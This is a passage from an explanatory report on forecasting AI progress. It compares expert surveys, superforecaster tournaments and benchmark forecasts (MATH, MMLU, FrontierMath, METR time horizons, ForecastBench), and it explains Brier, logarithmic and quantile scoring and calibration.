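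| Adamczewski's method, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore give 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so the later date isn't a correction of the earlier one. The bottom row also covers a much narrower range of years than the other two. Taking the median discards the most extreme opinions, which makes the panel look more certain.

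LEAP avoids much of this processing. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, each expert gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and the institute reports the median of the experts' medians. It fits curves only to show the full spread of opinion. Across the first three surveys, about half of that spread came from experts disagreeing with each other and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

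### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks each timing question in two ways. A random half of respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a year for each, while the other half get three time periods and give a probability for each. If respondents had firm beliefs about when machines would outperform people, the two groups' answers should agree.

Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who supplied years, and after 34 years among those who supplied probabilities. In all three surveys up to 2023, the group that supplied probabilities gave later forecasts. Nobody knows which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

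The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. In the published results, the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations (Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110). This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. The question about occupations comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away.

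If machines reach this level in 2060, they will do so 13 years later than the forecast for tasks (2047) and 56 years earlier than the forecast for occupations (2116), although both forecasts came from the same profession. AI Impacts has usually put the earlier date first. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes its headline date as biased because it leaves out the question about occupations.

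### The 13-year shift

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved only one year in the previous six, from 2061 to 2060. (AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year.)

The most likely cause of the shift is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys. A change in the questions can't explain it, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as nearly identical. The 2023 survey also invited authors from four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from this.

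The researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. They estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of feasibility moved one year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

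The shift is good evidence that researchers were surprised, but weaker evidence that their 2022 forecast was wrong, because 2047 and 2060 are both still in the future. The two forecasts also came from largely separate groups of respondents. LEAP plans to repeat some questions every year, which will show how the same person's forecasts change.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasts can be scored once their questions have answers. For an event that either happens or doesn't, LEAP uses the Brier score:

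Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, like the loss used to train a language model. A lower score is better under both rules.

In the XPT, the median expert gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median superforecaster gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835, and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. Their logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms, are 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters. The table adds a forecast of 50% and the scores each forecast would have received if AI had failed.

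| Forecast | Brier, success | Logarithmic, success | Brier, failure | Logarithmic, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Both groups scored much worse than a forecast of 50% would have. Their Brier scores are similar because 8.6% and 2.3% are both far from 100%. Their logarithmic scores differ more clearly, by 1.32, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities (about 3.7).

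The scores differ most for forecasts of zero. Someone who gave the event no chance would get a Brier score of 1, only slightly worse than the superforecasters, but an infinite logarithmic score. This would be a practical problem for a survey like AI Impacts', where at least 15% of those asked gave a 0% chance of machines outperforming humans within ten years, because the average logarithmic score would be infinite if machines did so.

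Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose an expert believes the chance is 8.6% but considers reporting some other number p. The expected Brier score is

0.086 × (1 − p)² + 0.914 × p²

and this is lowest when p = 0.086. A simpler penalty, such as the distance between p and the outcome, would reward the expert for rounding down to zero. Prizes can spoil this property. Tetlock and Karger note that large prizes for the top few can encourage people to exaggerate, since an extreme forecast has a better chance of coming first.

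Forecasts of a quantity need a different formula. For each percentile q, written as a fraction, LEAP compares the forecast x with the outcome y:

- if y is above x, the penalty is q × (y − x)
- if y is below x, the penalty is (1 − q) × (x − y)

Suppose an expert's 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile for a benchmark score are 40, 60 and 75, and the best system scores 80. The penalties are 0.25 × 40 = 10, 0.5 × 20 = 10 and 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. The 75th percentile missed by five points, but each of those points adds three times as much to the penalty as a point at the 25th percentile. This weighting gives experts a reason to set the 75th percentile high enough that they expect the outcome to exceed it only a quarter of the time.

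### Calibration and simple baselines

One event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. To test calibration, researchers collect many forecasts with similar probabilities and count how many of the events occur. If a panel gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events and three happen, that is only weak evidence of a problem, because a perfectly calibrated panel would see three or more about 7% of the time. With 100 such events, the chance of 30 or more happening would be less than one in a million. Panels have few resolved questions about AI, and many of those depend on the same new models, so tests of their calibration are still closer to the ten-event example.

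Calibration also isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If 30% of the events in a tournament happen, someone who gives 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A panel of calibrated people may not be calibrated as a group, because earlier research cited by Tetlock and Karger shows that an average of well-calibrated probability distributions is miscalibrated.

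A forecaster's score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a simple rule. Suppose the best result on a benchmark was 20% last year and is 35% now. An expert forecasts 45% for next year, and the result is 60%. The expert expected too little progress and missed by 15 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 25 points, but a straight line through the last two results gives 50% and misses by only 10. The expert correctly predicted that the benchmark would improve but added nothing to the straight-line forecast.

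The choice of trend line also matters. A straight line eventually passes 100%, so analysts often extend the odds of a correct answer instead. In this example, the odds rose from 0.25 to 0.54, and the same proportional increase would take them to 1.16, or a score of 54%. An analyst who picks the trend line after seeing the result can make almost any panel's forecasts look inaccurate.

For unlikely events, the equivalent of forecasting "no change" is forecasting that nothing will happen. Suppose one of ten such events occurs. A forecaster who gave every event 0% would have an average Brier score of 0.100, compared with 0.096 for one who gave each 2.3% and 0.090 for one who gave each 8.6%. All three scores look excellent and differ only slightly, so a panel can have a very good average even if it gave a low probability to the one event that mattered.

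Even the current value of the quantity being forecast can be uncertain. LEAP shows respondents past data alongside many questions, and it told them that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Part of any apparent growth by 2030 could therefore come from this revision rather than from a change in how people work.

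### Deciding what happened

Someone has to decide the outcome before a forecast can be scored, so a good question includes rules for doing so. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, names Epoch AI as the source for the best score. The rules exclude a harder set of problems that Epoch AI was adding at the time. If Epoch AI stops publishing scores, at least three experts from outside the panel help decide the outcome, and the institute can lower or reject a score if the problems have leaked into training data.

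Forecasts without such rules are hard to check. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its 2026 edition predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027 but doesn't define it. LEAP's eighth survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, and its median forecast was 2050. Because Benaich's report gives no definition, nobody can say how much of the 23-year gap between the two forecasts comes from differing definitions. Benaich does grade the report's predictions, and he judged two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

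When a question has no good outside source to settle it, LEAP can ask its panelists on the resolution date to estimate the true value and use their combined answer as the outcome. A related method rewards people for predicting what others will say, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the event. The XPT used this method for risks that nobody can check for decades. Both methods reward agreement with the panel, so they work well only if the panel tends to be right.

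LEAP's broadest question about AI progress describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. Experts forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid".

The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why the two are different, after another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, had noticed the problem. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing "rapid" if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

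0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

or 36%, although the expert's own probability of rapid progress is still 23%.

That calculation is about the panel's most common choice, but the real question asked for a share of the panel. Suppose the expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. LEAP scores the answer by its squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36%. If LEAP scored by the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely outcome. An expert with the same belief about AI throughout could therefore correctly answer 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

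It is unclear which question the respondents thought they were answering. The scenarios take up three and a half pages, and the question is not repeated after them. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too. If so, the published 23% averages answers to different questions, and no later calculation can separate them.

The institute corrected its report, which now describes 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the design, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a panel vote gives a definite result to score. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the error does not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which is supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the other results stand, but would have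 asked for each expert's own probability first and then added a second question about the panel for scoring. That would have taken respondents a little longer and provided the number most readers wanted.

Bouchard also objects to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who doubted that robots would get that far still had to choose "slow", so their answers look the same as those of people who thought the slow scenario was about right. Questions about a benchmark score avoid this problem because a forecaster can enter any number from the current score to 100%.

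## Benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks, including the famously inaccurate one on MATH. The group used Hypermind, a platform where people compete for prizes by forecasting. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

MATH requires worked-out answers and is not multiple choice. Planned Obsolescence reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best system in 2021 scored about 7%. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It measures how many photographs a network still classifies correctly after an attacker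 has slightly altered them to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result | Difference in points | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

If the four results were unrelated, two or more would fall outside a calibrated crowd's 90% intervals about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU both test language models, so their results were related, which makes two misses more likely but does less to explain the size of the miss on MATH.

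Robustness was the only benchmark where progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that safety was improving more slowly than capabilities. The evidence for that is weak, since it is a single result that was only a few points below the forecast and inside the forecast interval.

The MATH outcome also depended on a coincidence, because Google published Minerva's result on the day the question closed. Had Google published it a day later, the best result at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But Minerva's result would still have been a surprise, because the crowd expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva almost reached the 2025 forecast three years early. By the start of 2025, the best score was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the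 MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

### Who made the 2021 forecasts

The Hypermind contest seems to have been open to anyone on the platform, although Planned Obsolescence calls the forecasters superforecasters. The prizes were also small, about $20 per person for each question, so the forecasters might have been careless.

Steinhardt had a second forecast that helps to check this. For about $2,500, the forecasting group Samotsvety, which had a good track record and a particular interest in AI, predicted the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was already at roughly the 75th percentile of that forecast. Samotsvety's members were better paid than the first group of forecasters and could enter any distribution they liked, but they still expected much slower progress than occurred.

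Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a Samotsvety member who also competed on Hypermind, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above the 95th percentile of his forecast even without the limit. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have included the result, so the software may partly explain that miss. Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* reports that he finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 contest, slightly above average, despite missing badly on both benchmarks.

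The forecasters were not a panel of AI specialists, so the contest is direct evidence about professional and amateur forecasters but only indirect evidence about experts. Steinhardt, who is an expert, was surprised in 2021 that the crowd expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and believed that most other researchers had even lower expectations. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was so far beyond what models could do. These are recollections and impressions, though, and no group of researchers wrote down forecasts that could be compared with the crowd's.

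### The forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt responded to the miss by making forecasts for the following year. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt describes a one-hour exercise with the research group in July 2022. MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark's release, largely because of Minerva. Another twelve months at that rate would give

50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%

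On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after a large early jump. Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which gives a forecast of 71%. The group also listed improvements that someone could easily make to Minerva, and put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%. The median forecast on Metaculus was 74%, and Steinhardt moved the final forecast slightly towards it.

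For MMLU, the group started from a gap between two existing models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the 19 science and mathematics subjects, scoring 75% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would score

67.5 + (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Steinhardt's median forecast was about 83% after he allowed for further improvements. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, lower than a developer could expect from combining what Chinchilla and Minerva had already done.

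The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) judges that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better still. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month of information. The MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Since people working from the same public facts made both good and bad forecasts, fast progress alone doesn't explain the bad ones.

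Two results are too few to establish that Steinhardt or Metaculus was calibrated, and the MATH result also depended on which training data the rules allowed. The research that set the MATH record included a better way to choose among a model's answers. This method added about 10 points, but it did not count because it used training data that the rules did not allow. If it had counted, the score would have been close to 80%, and Metaculus' median of 74% would have been too low instead of too high.

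The 2023 results also give some evidence of how much adaptation to a domain contributed. GPT-4 set the MMLU record with five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. Its developers also trained it on its own checked solutions. Steinhardt puts the gain over the previous record at 18 points and guesses that a larger and better-trained general model raised the score by 11, training on its own solutions raised it by 8, and the smaller amount of mathematical text lowered it by 1. If that is roughly right, continued pretraining on mathematics, which had helped Minerva so much, explains none of the next year's gain.

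### AI questions in the 2022 tournament

The XPT tests experts more directly, because AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The last row is the gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad.

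| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute concludes that both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. The averages make the experts look worse than they were. If the figures for the three benchmarks are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions and fall below 25% a quarter of the time. The experts' figures of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% are all below 50%, but none is extreme. Three unrelated results would all exceed a calibrated forecaster's median one time in eight.

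The superforecasters did worse by this standard. Two of their three figures are below 10%, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster only about 3% of the time if the results were unrelated. The olympiad question doesn't belong in the same calculation, because it asked whether an event would happen, and the probability of such an event need not average 50%.

The tournament collected a first round of forecasts around the time Google published Minerva. In that round, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, only five points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt attributes this to their not knowing about the Minerva result, and thinks the experts may have done better simply because they did. By the final round, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially. One participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate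 future progress", so the final forecasts already included a correction for the earlier miss, but they were still too low.

A few specialists knew even more. One person who entered both the tournament and the Hypermind contest later said they had skipped the MMLU questions because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. An AI expert can therefore have information that a superforecaster cannot get by research.

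The tournament also had only a few dozen AI experts, and a different few dozen could have given noticeably different medians. Because the group was small, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the forecasts of all the tournament's experts alongside those of the AI experts.

Experts also seem to forecast better when they give careful numbers in a contest. In the AI Impacts survey of mid-2022, researchers expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, and Planned Obsolescence counts this as achieved within a few months. Steinhardt's low opinion of experts' forecasts in 2022 came from hallway conversations, and it improved after he saw the numbers experts gave in the tournament. Effort and prizes may explain the difference. Selection could too, since researchers who volunteer for a forecasting tournament are probably better at forecasting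 than those who don't.

### Climate technology and simple baselines

Forecasters in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction on climate technology. Green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and direct air capture (removal of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere) both developed much more slowly than expected.

| Outcome in 2024 | Climate experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
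|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. This counts against the idea that panels are generally too cautious about technology. In both fields, the specialists expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts' greater accuracy could therefore come from insight into AI or from a habit of optimism about their own field, and four AI questions are too few to show which.

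Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The experts' lead on the AI questions disappears in the full set, which is a reason for caution in citing those questions as evidence that experts beat superforecasters.

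Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals were. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

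The best score so far on an AI benchmark can't fall, so a forecast of no change is always either exactly right or too low. Trend lines can also fail badly when a benchmark is new, and in 2021 MATH had hardly any history to extend. A year later, the straight line Steinhardt calculated pointed to 85.1%, 15.5 points too high, while Metaculus' median was only 4.4 points too high. So although the tournament's participants added little to simple rules on average, this doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results better than the experts did.

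A larger set of AI questions suggests that the underestimates were specific to benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared these outcomes with the crowd's forecasts. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, also seemed to grow more slowly than forecast, but the evidence for this was weaker. Across all 69 questions, the forecasts were not significantly biased in either direction.

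Prieto doubts that some of those other measures are good indicators of AI progress. One was the computing power of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was the number of papers posted in six months, which may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, or soon afterwards. But the benchmark results alone can't support a general claim that AI outpaces forecasts. People chose benchmarks like MATH for their difficulty, and when systems start near zero, their scores have far more room to exceed forecasts than to fall short of them.

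## Benchmark forecasts made since late 2024

By the end of 2024, forecasters knew about the misses on MATH and MMLU and had seen the first reasoning models. Some of their forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact, two were clearly too slow and one was too fast. Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too slow, a few of them by years.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Respondents also expected fast progress. Half thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030, whereas the corresponding date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 2047.

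RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2. A model scores 0 if it doesn't improve on the code it starts with and 1 if it matches a human expert. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real problems from Python software projects, and Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. The starting scores in brackets in the table include results from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which appeared around the time the survey opened.

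| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

Four of the five results landed above the median forecast, two of them only barely. If the forecasts were calibrated, at least four results would land above the median about 19% of the time, even if the results were independent. The survey is therefore poor evidence that forecasters generally underestimate the pace of progress.

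Some of the forecasts match the results less closely than they appear to. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved the RE-Bench result on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a later correction raised that score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

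The forecast for Cybench was clearly too low. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and many of them expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. Others called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from past scores. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that laboratories were competing on the benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Both points were reasonable, but the forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more problems than all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark, which together had solved only 87%.

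Forecasters who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. The forecasters as a group were much less accurate about AI companies' revenue, which they underestimated by about half.

### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

The experts and superforecasters on LEAP's panel forecast FrontierMath scores less accurately than the AI Digest's younger crowd. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who joined the panel in August 2025, reports forecasting a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most panelists, but AI passed 32% before the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

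A trend line could have done much better or only somewhat better, depending on its starting score. Suppose an analyst at the end of 2025 extended the odds of a correct answer, as in the earlier example. The score had risen from 2% to 40.7% in a year, so the odds had risen 34-fold, from 0.020 to 0.686. Another year at that rate would give odds of 23, or a score of 96%. If the analyst started instead from o3's 24%, which came within weeks of the 2% score, the odds had risen only 2.2-fold, and the same method would give 60%.

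A yes-or-no question about the same benchmark gives a different impression. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved as "no", so anyone who gave it a high probability scored badly. But AI passed 85% within nine months after the deadline, so a forecaster who expected this in 2025 was much closer to the truth than one who expected it in 2030. The question's scoring could not reflect that difference.

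GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) soon after the survey closed. The panel's forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, whatever later models score on newer problems, so the experts' median forecast of 14% for 2026 is certain to be too low.

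The size of the miss is harder to judge because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment under the institute's post. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck matters a great deal with so few problems. A model that solves a third of such problems in the long run would score anywhere from 13% to 53% on about 95% of sets this size. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, and the top scorer tends to be one that got lucky.

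### Time horizons

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The 80% horizon is the working time at which that curve crosses 80%.

LEAP asked about the 80% horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase over the earlier record was 84% of the growth the median expert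 had expected by the end of the year.

The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining eight and a half months implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the trend before it updated its tasks in early 2026. The newer pace of a doubling every three and a half months would give about eight hours, which the median expert did not expect until 2030 and the median member of the public did not expect until 2037. The calculation is rough because models come out at irregular intervals and METR measures them with a delay. Todd forecast six hours for the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, and in October considered this on track.

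*METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that credits reinforcement learning with the faster trend, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

Even a forecaster who knew METR's work well was too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey and later joined METR, forecast the time horizon at 50% success for the end of the year. The record was about five hours, and continuing the trend since 2019 would give slightly under 20 hours by then. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about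 12 hours.

That measurement had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was compatible both with hardly any progress and with a result far above Cotra's range. METR had few tasks that take people more than a day, and it had often guessed their human working times instead of measuring them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since 8 May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Cotra put nearly four-fifths of the probability above that limit, and METR would have needed harder tasks to tell whether the final figure was 20 hours or 40. The 80% horizon should be less affected for now, because it falls at shorter tasks.

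The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted partly to the easier range would tend to overestimate later growth. Even so, the forecasts were too low, which makes the later progress more surprising.

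METR published an update in November 2026 with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models did less well on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. LEAP's question covers only tasks that a program can score automatically, so a forecast that was too low for those tasks might have been about right for work that requires more judgement.

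### Forecasting as a domain

Forecasting is itself a narrow domain, and LEAP asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares the forecasts of AI systems and superforecasters. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

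By July, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The panel's dates of 2030 and 2033 could still prove right, since matching superforecasters falls short of beating them, but those dates now look very late. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who simply extended the trend line had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

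ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from regularly updated data, such as share prices or economic statistics. It takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and these often concern single events that require more judgement. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

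The institute's statistics are consistent with parity but don't prove it. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but the AI systems could still be slightly worse, with too few questions to show it.

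Before the July results, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had criticised the institute in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for collecting the human forecasts only once, in 2024. AI systems now answer entirely different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to make the two comparable. Good Judgment also objected that many of the questions favour AI because they depend on looking up data, and that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, neither of which the benchmark measures. According to Good Judgment, many panelists who predicted an early win for AI also argued that such a win would mean little.

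Another objection concerns the number of attempts. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 5% chance of coming out ahead by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64% if the systems' luck is independent. This was a good reason to distrust a single winner. It is less convincing now that 17 submissions rank above the superforecasters in early results on the data questions, although those systems share some of their luck because they answer similar questions.

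Good Judgment also pointed out that superforecasters were far ahead on market questions, scoring 0.40 against 0.59 for the nearest AI system (lower is better). That lead disappeared within five months. The objection about the 2024 forecasts still applies, and the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable every year. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

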